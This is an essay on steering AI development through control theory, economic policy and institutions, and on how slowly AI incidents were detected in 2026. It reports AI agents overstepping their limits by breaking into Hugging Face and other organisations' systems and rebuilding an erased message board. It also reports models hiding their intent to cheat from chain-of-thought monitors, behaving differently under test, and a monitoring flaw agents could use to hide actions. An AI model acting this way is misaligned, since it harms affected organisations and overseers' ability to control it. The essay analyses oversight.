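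Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports similar figures. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates come with wide uncertainty, and they only weakly confirm Gould and Bostock's because both rest on the same group's modelling. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement from January 2027. A company could instead bring out a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last, and hardly wait at all.

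Some of the waiting may also overlap with work that would have happened anyway. If a company already spends ten days testing a new model before its researchers may use it, a 14-day rule adds only four days. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth rate of time horizons as proportional to that of computing power, so halving one halves the other. A waiting period doesn't change the supply of chips, so under the model's assumptions it might slow progress very little. The paper describes its central assumption, that computing power for experiments drives improvements in algorithms, as contestable. That assumption rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, which is what the waiting period is meant to restrain.

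Gould and Bostock quote Amodei calling the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators can push them in until each split causes one more on average, which holds the power steady, or fewer than one, which shuts the reactor down. In the equation, rods can lower *a* to zero or below. A waiting period lengthens the time between generations of AI without reducing how much each generation improves the next, so *a* falls but stays above zero. Even with a 90-day wait, the gap in the table doubles every seven months.

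Delayed neutrons are a closer comparison. In a uranium reactor, fewer than one neutron in a hundred emerges seconds or more after the atom splits. The rest, called prompt neutrons, emerge at once. Operators run the reactor so that the chain reaction cannot continue without the delayed neutrons, which makes its power change slowly enough for people and machinery to respond. This protection disappears if the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone. For AI, the equivalent of prompt neutrons is research with models that have already completed their waiting period. If those models can keep the loop going by themselves, holding back the newest one for two months does little, which is the weakness Gould and Bostock's simulation showed.

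Reactor operators also adjust control rods in response to instrument readings, whereas a fixed 14-day wait is the same length whether the newest model looks safe or alarming. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait, which would make it a form of feedback control, provided the agency could tell when to lengthen it.

Waiting can also increase u. Anthropic's rule, as The Business Times describes it, restricts research on upcoming models and appears to let the company use its newest model on safeguards immediately. The case for Anthropic's other delay depends almost entirely on increasing u. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed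 limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That number comes from the company itself and is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

### Correcting a system that rebuilds itself

The AI researcher Beren Millidge applies control theory to the narrower problem of keeping one AI system's aims in line with what people want (its alignment) while the system improves itself. In his view, many writers assume that developers must instil exactly the right values before the system starts improving itself, then hope those values survive. He compares this to sending a rocket to Mars by choosing the perfect launch angle. Turbulence would ruin this plan, and an engineer who had never heard of feedback might conclude that spaceflight was impossible. Real rockets arrive because they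 measure and correct their course along the way.

Millidge expects feedback to help with alignment for similar reasons. If people can keep correcting a system, its starting values need only be roughly right, and a crude understanding of how it changes is enough. The controller can also be far simpler than what it controls, as a thermostat is simpler than the movement of air in a house. This matters if people hope to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

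For sensors, he suggests frequent tests of behaviour and methods for inspecting the model's internals. To make corrections, developers could retrain the model or adjust its internal activity directly. They would also need a set-point defined precisely enough to compute. The relation between a correction and its effect can be complicated, but the correction must always move the system in the intended direction.

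Millidge proposes handling delay by pausing the system after each round of self-improvement, for as long as the checks take. In the equation, a delay does harm only because x grows while people wait, so even slow checks are fast enough if nothing grows while they run. His proposal covers a single system under one developer's control, and he considers a halt to AI progress as a whole very unlikely.

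Readers on LessWrong replied that Millidge had assumed away the hard part. One pointed out that the set-point for an AI's values is vague and that nobody can reliably measure how close a model is to it. With a trustworthy measure, the reader argued, developers could train the model towards the target without control theory. Another thought Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists. In this reader's view, they mainly fear that an AI will have the wrong goals from the start and accept correction only while it is too weak to gain by resisting, not that small errors will grow from one generation to the next.

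The first reply goes a little too far. A system that keeps rebuilding itself would need repeated measurement and correction even if the measure were good, and control theory studies how to do that. But the reply is right about where the difficulty lies, and the problem raised in the second reply makes it worse. If a model behaves well only because it is being tested, the measurements will show success while the gap widens. Training on those measurements could reward concealment, the opposite of the intended effect. Millidge himself says full observability will probably require significant advances in interpretability.

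Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues for a more formal use of control theory. He finds that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. He also finds no shared account of where each safeguard acts or how it affects the others. To address the second problem, he proposes a stack of ten layers, running from physical hardware through training and behaviour up to regulation, each with its own measurements and means of control. When a problem appears near the top, such as harm to the public, the correction has to pass back down through the layers, perhaps as far as the training data, and each layer is likely to add delay.

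The main objection to Perrier's proposal is that neural networks are too complicated for formal methods. He replies that stochastic control, a branch of control theory, is designed to handle uncertainty. It can show that a system will probably stay within safe bounds, though not that it always will. That is a reasonable standard, since engineers accept small probabilities of failure in aircraft and bridges. But engineers estimate those probabilities using tested models of how the materials behave, and nobody yet has an equally good model of how a network's behaviour changes as it learns.

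Perrier's own toy example shows how much depends on the sensor. In simplified form it is

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise
y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of all the model's adjustable numbers, u is the correction the developer applies to them, and y is a single safety score, such as a measure of toxic language. The list c specifies how much each number contributes to the score, and Perrier assumes the developer knows it. The system is completely controllable because u can change every number in w. But it is almost completely unobservable, because the score depends on only one combination of what may be billions of numbers. A developer could hold the toxicity score steady through many updates while everything else about the model drifted.

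## How does steering through institutions differ from controlling a machine?

The developer in Perrier's toy example can adjust every number in the model, and nothing in the model changes just because a correction is coming. A government trying to change the course of AI development is in a weaker position because its citizens disagree about the target, courts limit its powers, and the companies it regulates read its draft rules and plan around them. Economists faced most of these problems decades ago, when they tried to manage national economies with methods borrowed from engineering.

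### The economy as a machine

A. W. Phillips trained as an electrical engineer before he became an economist. In 1949 he built a machine that used coloured water running through pipes and tanks to represent money moving through the British economy. In papers published in 1954 and 1957, he treated economic policy as a feedback problem, with the desired level of output as the set-point and government spending as a lever.

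Phillips compared several ways of responding when output fell short. Spending in proportion to the current shortfall narrows it but never quite closes it. Spending in proportion to the accumulated shortfall closes it but tends to overshoot. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* gives the example of a car on cruise control that falls below 60 on a climb and might compensate by doing 80 on the way down. Responding to how fast the shortfall is changing damps these swings.

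The timing of a policy matters as much as its strength. Suppose output rises and falls on a regular four-year cycle, and the government tries to offset half of each swing. If its spending takes effect at once, the swings shrink by half. If the spending takes effect two years late, money meant for the slump arrives during the boom, and the swings become 50% larger than with no policy. Any delay between about 10 and 38 months makes the swings larger. The danger was greater in Phillips's own models, because each mistimed correction added to the disturbance that the next one had to offset.

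Some economists concluded that governments should not try to respond to each swing in the economy. Chatelain and Ralf write that Milton Friedman proposed in 1948 that budget rules stay the same through booms and slumps, leaving the private sector to stabilise itself. Anthropic's fixed 14-day wait is closer to Friedman's approach than to Phillips's.

### People who see the correction coming

In 1958 Phillips reported that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low, based on data from 1861 to 1957. Other economists turned this into a curve relating unemployment to inflation, and some governments took it to mean that they could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. According to Humphrey (1986), the relationship started to break down as soon as policymakers tried to exploit it.

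An equation that Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use shows why:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* is the rate it tends to return to, x is actual inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ sets how strongly a surprise affects employment. Suppose u* is 5% and λ is 0.5.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5% |
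| 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 4% | 6% | 4% |
| 6% | 2% | 7% |

The first burst of extra inflation works because nobody expected it. Once people expect 4%, the government needs 6% to get the same result, and returning to 2% after that means a period of high unemployment.

Economists estimate from past data how people behave, then use the estimates to predict the effects of a new policy. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) concludes that people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the behaviour that the economists assumed was fixed. In one of the paper's examples, households know that a tax increase is temporary, so they draw on their savings instead of cutting back, and the tax restrains spending less than the earlier data would suggest.

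The same problem affects forecasts of AI policy. Simulations of a waiting period rely on assumptions about how AI companies work, but companies might reorganise their research around a real waiting period. For example, a company could avoid Amodei's proposed wait by making small upgrades.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, applies the point to measurements. In Humphrey's wording, an observed statistical regularity will collapse once the authorities try to exploit it for policy. People often shorten this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Surgeons whose reputations depend on their patients' death rates, for example, can improve their figures by refusing the sickest patients. Likewise, a law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power gives companies a reason to stay just below the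 threshold and use more computing power when the model runs. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies may also split or relabel a system to avoid a risk category, so that compliance rises while the harm moves somewhere less visible.

Kydland and Prescott found a further problem that arises even when a government is well informed and well intentioned. They imagine a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. If people build there anyway, protecting their houses becomes worthwhile. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. An AI company could do something similar by getting hospitals and banks to rely on its model before regulators make a rule, since few governments would then want to switch it off.

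The remedy is to commit to a rule in advance and keep to it when breaking it becomes tempting. Cancelling the patent on a drug that has already been invented would make the drug cheaper, but a government that did this would soon see fewer inventions. AI regulators will face the same temptation with incident reports. Punishing a company for a failure it has disclosed may seem right in that case, but it discourages other companies from disclosing theirs.

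Policymakers can use feedback to steer an economy under a rule that the public knows. Many central banks, beginning with New Zealand's in 1990, have announced an inflation target and adjusted interest rates in response to what they observe. Kydland and Prescott therefore went too far when they concluded that control theory could not apply to economic planning if people's expectations were rational, meaning that people made no systematic mistakes in predicting policy. Lucas himself thought the effects of announced and well-understood rules might be predictable, but that those of unannounced decisions were not.

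### Disputed goals and shared controls

A thermostat maintains a temperature that someone has already chosen, but people disagree about what AI development should aim for. Amodei wants the frontier to advance more slowly, while others in the industry, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, would rather get the engineering right without slowing down. Acemoglu is more concerned with whether AI replaces workers. Better measurements would help all of them but could not settle which goal should come first.

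Several controllers may also act on the same system. If a room's heater is set to 24 degrees and its air conditioner to 18, both run constantly and neither reaches its target. Something like this happened in the United States in the early 1980s, when the government cut taxes and increased military spending while the central bank kept interest rates high to bring down inflation. With AI, one ministry can subsidise data centres while another writes rules to slow the AI work done in them.

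A machine can be controlled using sensor readings, but steering an institution often depends on reports from people who have an interest in the results. A car company, for example, benefits from low emissions figures. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official tests and reduced emissions during them. American regulators exposed this in 2015, after years of relying on test results that did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road.

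A regulator may have a workable measure but lack the legal authority to use it. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested for COVID-19, because it thought the workplace safety agency probably lacked the authority to issue it. Even legal authority may not be enough. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1920, but so many people kept drinking that it repealed the ban in 1933.

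Engineers can test a controller thousands of times before relying on it, but a country usually gets one attempt at a policy, while other conditions are also changing. When the United States introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974, annual road deaths fell from about 54,000 to 45,000. Petrol was also scarce that year and people drove less, so it was unclear how much of the fall was due to the limit. Better evidence came years later, from comparing states that raised their limits at different times.

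Regulators depend on the companies they regulate for expertise and information, and sometimes for much of the checking. The US aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking of its own 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that whoever controls the finance and infrastructure of AI can shape the terms on which everyone else, including governments, makes decisions. A regulator that rents its computing power from the companies it supervises would find it hard to shut them down.

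### Having enough responses

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described another limit in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations, and Ashby used "variety" for the number of distinct states that something can take. His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must counter. More generally,

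number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

If 100 different problems can arise and a regulator has ten responses, it cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below ten. This limit assumes that any one response leads to a different outcome for each problem. When one response can deal with many problems, the regulator needs fewer responses. Halting a training run, for instance, works against many different problems, though it is too drastic for most of them.

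An AI regulator that can only issue warnings or ban a model outright will handle many problems badly. It could ask for more powers, or reduce the variety it faces, for example by requiring every company to report incidents in the same format. Sharing the work among several bodies also makes more responses available, which helps if the bodies can avoid working against each other.

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, tried to apply these ideas to an industrial sector. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile was nationalising companies faster than it could learn to run them. A young official, Fernando Flores, invited Beer to help. Beer reasoned that no office in Santiago could have enough responses for every factory, so the factories should deal with most problems themselves.

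The system he designed, Project Cybersyn, collected production figures from factories by telex, a network of teleprinters. A computer in the capital compared the figures with the expected range and warned the factory if they fell outside it. The warning went to a higher level only if the factory failed to fix the problem within an agreed time. Beer's team also built a prototype operations room, with seven chairs facing screens, and worked on a simulator of the economy.

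When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where goods were running short and which trucks and roads were still available. This helped them keep supplies moving, but it did not end the strike, which lasted until Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. A coup overthrew him in September 1973, before the full system was in operation.

Cybersyn thus showed that quick communication can help a government cope in an emergency. It did not show that a government could steer an economy by feedback, because the software covered only part of the nationalised sector and the simulator never guided policy. Beer's design also had no way to resolve disputes over goals. It could detect the shortages caused by the truck owners' strike over a plan for a state transport company, but it could not settle who should own the trucks.

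### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues start from the position of the person who would have to refuse. They argue that organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to stop anything. Microsoft's draft code of conduct forbids its AI models to resist shutdown, but institutional control also requires someone who can decide to shut them down. Rosenbacke and colleagues put three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

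1. Which people in the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What happens once AI is producing new AI too quickly for people to check?

They want answers with details that a communications department could not supply on its own. Each answer must name a person, give a date, and include a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. It must also describe a mechanism for stopping that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that no one has done either.

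The first measure Rosenbacke and colleagues propose is to name a person for every consequential decision. Before acting, the organisation would record the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether it could still be undone. Each AI agent that a company leaves running would need a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but warn that the figure is rough because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey.

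The second measure is a supervisor inside each company who has an employee's access but is paid from a pooled fund and does not report to the chief executive. The supervisor could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had said who outside the company could stop any of its actions.

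Under the third measure, companies would publish how long each new generation of AI took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. No particular ratio is safe. But if a company starts on the next generation before anyone has assessed the serious problems in the last, it builds up what the authors call review debt. Each company would therefore state in advance which checks it must complete before the next step. In control theory terms, the checking time is part of the delay, and publishing it would let outsiders see whether the delay was growing.

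A company could start on its own by publishing its decision records, the two times, and a list of who holds each power. A contract would then give an outsider the authority to stop the company, and a law would bind companies that refused to sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication now. Their proposal is easier to adopt because it requires nobody to slow down, but publication alone would give nobody new power to intervene.

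To support starting small, they collected fifty older mechanisms for refusing, checking or waiting, including football referees, quarantine for ships, and the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. They report that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Their table gives the idea behind each mechanism and a reference, but does not systematically describe how it began. Some entries do not fit that pattern. The 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites needed both countries' agreement, and the Basel III capital rules for banks came from an international committee.

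Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the list illustrates principles and is not evidence that the mechanisms would work for AI. One of their examples, the circuit breaker that halts a stock market after a sharp fall, has worked in some markets but not in others. China introduced its own version in January 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days, apparently because investors reacted to the rule, much as Lucas would have expected, by rushing to sell before trading stopped.

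*Who Can Say No?* is most useful as a test of whether institutional control exists. An organisation that cannot name anyone able to stop a training run probably lacks such control, whatever its written policies. The case that the three measures would improve safety is much weaker, and Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the theories they draw on establishes it. People with formal power may also fail to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

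### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" more narrowly, for technical and operational measures that prevent a failure before or while a system is running. It uses "oversight" for work done afterwards or through policy and governance, such as finding failures, repairing the damage and giving companies reasons to avoid a repeat. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads someone to use a control. For example, if testers find a dangerous fault before release, somebody still has to fix the model or hold it back.

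On these definitions, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose mostly oversight. Decision records and checking times reveal problems, and even a supervisor's order to halt works only if there is a way to stop the system. The distinction matters for laws that require "human oversight", because a company could comply by having someone approve decisions too quickly to judge them. Manheim and Homewood warn that a human in the loop can be little more than a formality.

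On one account, controlling a system requires understanding it and getting enough feedback about it. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers understand it well enough to set its limits in advance. An AI agent can also act too fast for a person to follow, but nobody can yet specify everything it must not do.

Oversight after the fact is enough if people can reverse the harm, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent payment. It can also deter carelessness and help other companies avoid the same mistake. But companies have reasons to hide failures or not look hard for them, so Manheim and Homewood think outside audits may be necessary. They think oversight after the fact is not enough to prevent a loss of control over AI, because by then it may be too late to reverse the harm.

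### Who may steer

Institutions also have some advantages over machines. Engineers can build forecasts into a controller, but it cannot detect that its designers left out something important. Governments can recognize such omissions, commit to rules in advance, and revise them later. In 1987, before the worst harm to the ozone layer had occurred, a group of countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of certain chemicals that damage it. The agreement included regular scientific reviews, and within five years its members had strengthened it to a near-total ban in rich countries.

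Deciding how often to revise a rule is its own problem. In *AI of Theseus*, a proposal for research on how people could update the rules for AI, Zargham and Hedges point out that changing a system after every complaint may invite manipulation or constant reversals, while saving complaints for a periodic review causes delay. They suggest using control theory to help design institutions, partly because people's values change over time.

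Institutions also have the advantage of legitimacy. People often obey a rule they dislike if they accept the process that produced it, so the government needs less force to apply it. Anyone who sets the pace of AI development for a whole society needs this kind of acceptance, unlike someone operating a machine.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to giving that role to the heads of AI companies. He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine and that his September proposals may be good ideas. But Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions come first. He argues that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them if they got in its way.

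Karpf is especially doubtful about Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. He also expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff around them to apply for jobs there eventually. The pooled fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would stop a company from paying its own supervisors, but it would not close the salary gap. They also suggest a waiting period before supervisors can join the company, which might help more.

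History only partly supports Karpf's claim that such monitoring fails without government. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, the New York clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments, examined its members before the United States had a central bank. It could suspend or expel a bank that failed an examination, a serious threat because banks needed the association to do business. AI companies do not depend on their evaluators in the same way. Cloud providers, insurers or large customers could create similar pressure by refusing to deal with unsupervised companies, but until they do, Karpf's objection is strong.

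Amodei has since outlined legislation, so the charge that he wants the industry to regulate itself fits his position less well than it did in September. Karpf's deeper objection is to companies shaping the rules that will bind them. Company heads can slow their own work without anyone's permission, and they know things about their models that no legislator does. But the pace of the whole industry determines how much risk other people bear, and those people did not choose the heads of AI companies. An elected government has a better claim to decide, though only on behalf of its own citizens. To decide well, it would need staff who can judge what the companies tell them. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so such staff would be expensive.

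## Can those who would steer see what is happening in time?

Even officials skilled enough to judge what AI companies tell them would depend on the companies knowing what their own systems are doing, and in 2026 the companies often did not know. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems, and the developers, the victims and the public took weeks or months to find out.

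### How long the news took

OpenAI had early signs of the trouble that led to the July attack on Hugging Face, but its engineers fixed what they saw without knowing what larger problem it was part of. Metz and Stone (2026) report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed by 26 May that models under test had reached the open internet. OpenAI's incident report also lists an outage that its agents caused in early July. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a September brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up, add that OpenAI erased the agents' message board while rebuilding a service the agents relied on, and that they had another board within days of the evaluations restarting.

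The attack began on 11 July, 46 days after the team's discovery, and the agents carried out much of it within 13 hours. Few organisations can investigate a problem and agree on a response that quickly, so the realistic chance to prevent the attack was in the six weeks before it. OpenAI has since conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

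In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report mentioned a stolen credential, but researchers thought the probing went further than that.

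| Event | Developer noticed | Those affected learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face, 13 May | At least partly by August | Full extent in September | Partly in August, more on 16 September |
| OpenAI models reach the open internet, by 26 May | 26 May, but understood only in July | Unclear | August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
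| Incident involving Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | Unclear |
| Claude models enter outside organisations' systems, from April | Late July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Incident at Google, May | Unclear | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September |

Anthropic's delay was almost entirely due to not checking records it already had. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. It went public nine days after OpenAI did, when the earliest evidence had been in its files for about three months or more.

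Incidents this rare are hard to find, though. Three in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. An automatic filter that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand would raise about 141 false alarms alongside the three real ones. People can check that many in a one-off search, but they would struggle if the filter ran on everything a company's agents did.

In the Medicare case, the Australian government heard of the incident after 84 days, and could not begin to decide anything until then. That delay is nearly half of the 5.8 months available in the simple control model if the gap doubles every four months. The comparison is loose because a single incident doesn't measure the gap, but it suggests that noticing and reporting can take up a large share of the available time.

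These dates probably understate the problem, since they cover only incidents that somebody eventually found. Two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs in May came before that period.

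### What tests can no longer show

Developers want to learn what a model can do from tests before they learn it from an incident. But a test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, because a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, points out that models had largely exhausted the benchmarks of the GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4. METR had the same difficulty measuring time horizons above 16 hours.

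Tests also favour tasks that are easy to mark. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index behind its November estimate of Anthropic's speed measures such tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. The index could also underestimate future progress if automating more research tasks speeds it up further.

A model may behave differently when it can tell someone is testing it. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of testing and training. More realistic tests would help, but they also carry a risk, since Anthropic's incidents all happened during evaluations.

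Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, known as a chain of thought, and developers use other models to scan it for signs of trouble. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is going to do. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and often still cheated. OpenAI now says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

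The strongest models may also be ones that outsiders have never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump. Estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic changed as newer models entered the data. The system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR, which included newer unreleased models, estimated 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

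Anthropic's employees also lack a reliable measure of how much AI speeds up the company's work. In informal polls, they estimated that the company's latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The public must take much of METR's estimate on trust because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason to withhold the details from rivals, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a government agency that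 can protect secrets.

Companies can be more open when the subject is less sensitive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The report was about the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, so METR had less need to reveal how to build better models.

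### Acting on thin evidence

A government that waits for clear proof of a danger may get it too late to act, while one that acts early may impose costly rules against a danger that never appears. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. The idea resembles Collingridge's dilemma but emphasizes sudden leaps in capability more, since these can leave little time between the first solid evidence and the harm.

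The more a response would cost, the more evidence it needs. Suppose that halting a set of evaluations for two weeks would cost a company $5 million and that a serious breach would do $200 million of damage. The halt is worthwhile if it has more than a 2.5% chance of preventing the breach. Odd network traffic from a model built to find security flaws might well justify a halt on those terms. A law that would cost an economy billions of dollars needs a much stronger case, especially if it would be hard to repeal. The dilemma is therefore mild for cheap, reversible precautions, and uncertainty does little to excuse OpenAI's failure to act in May.

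Waiting also helps less if evidence about today's systems does not carry over to later ones. The UN panel warned that stopping the Hugging Face incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. The lack of serious harm so far might only mean that models have not yet been capable enough to cause it.

The International AI Safety Report describes one way to ease the dilemma: deciding in advance what evidence will trigger what response. The debate over how much proof is enough then happens before anyone has a product waiting for release. Anthropic's safety policy partly takes this approach, setting a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. After reading the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised the company's own analysis in the following weeks. Setting a threshold in advance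 still leaves open who decides when a company has crossed it and how quickly they must decide.

### What incident reports can do

One company's report can prompt another to check its own records, as when Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had told other developers about the activity it noticed on 26 May, Anthropic might have started up to eight weeks earlier. OpenAI did not yet understand what it had seen, so an effective reporting system would have to accept reports of odd activity that developers can't yet explain. American aviation has had a similar system since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses from pilots. Pilots send these reports to NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them.

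Reporting deadlines often start when an organisation becomes aware of a problem. European data-protection law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours from that point to tell the authorities about a breach. Such a deadline would not have shortened the months in which Anthropic was unaware of the problem, and it could give companies a reason not to look for problems. It would work better if companies also had to search their records regularly.

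OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. In one case, involving a repository of software packages called RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's staff had not realised its AI was responsible until the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, became involved. Independent researchers will probably keep catching some of what companies miss, but only where the activity leaves traces they can see, because they cannot search a company's internal logs.

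### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could search those logs. In September Amodei promised a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

A small trial had already shown that the idea could work. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. The researchers found several flaws in its monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.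 The findings became public on 22 October, 72 days after the trial ended.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) notes that a group of evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Later in October, Anthropic also brought in six METR researchers and gave them company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications, except for narrow categories of redaction.

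OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

| Evaluator and company | People or duration | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | One researcher each, three weeks | A broad summary only; could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six researchers | Narrow redactions, which METR may describe and dispute |
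| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | May use staff discussions only if OpenAI attests to the finding or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks | No public results on models used only internally |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, and the company limits whom they may talk to. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but its first assessment covers one large reinforcement learning run. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

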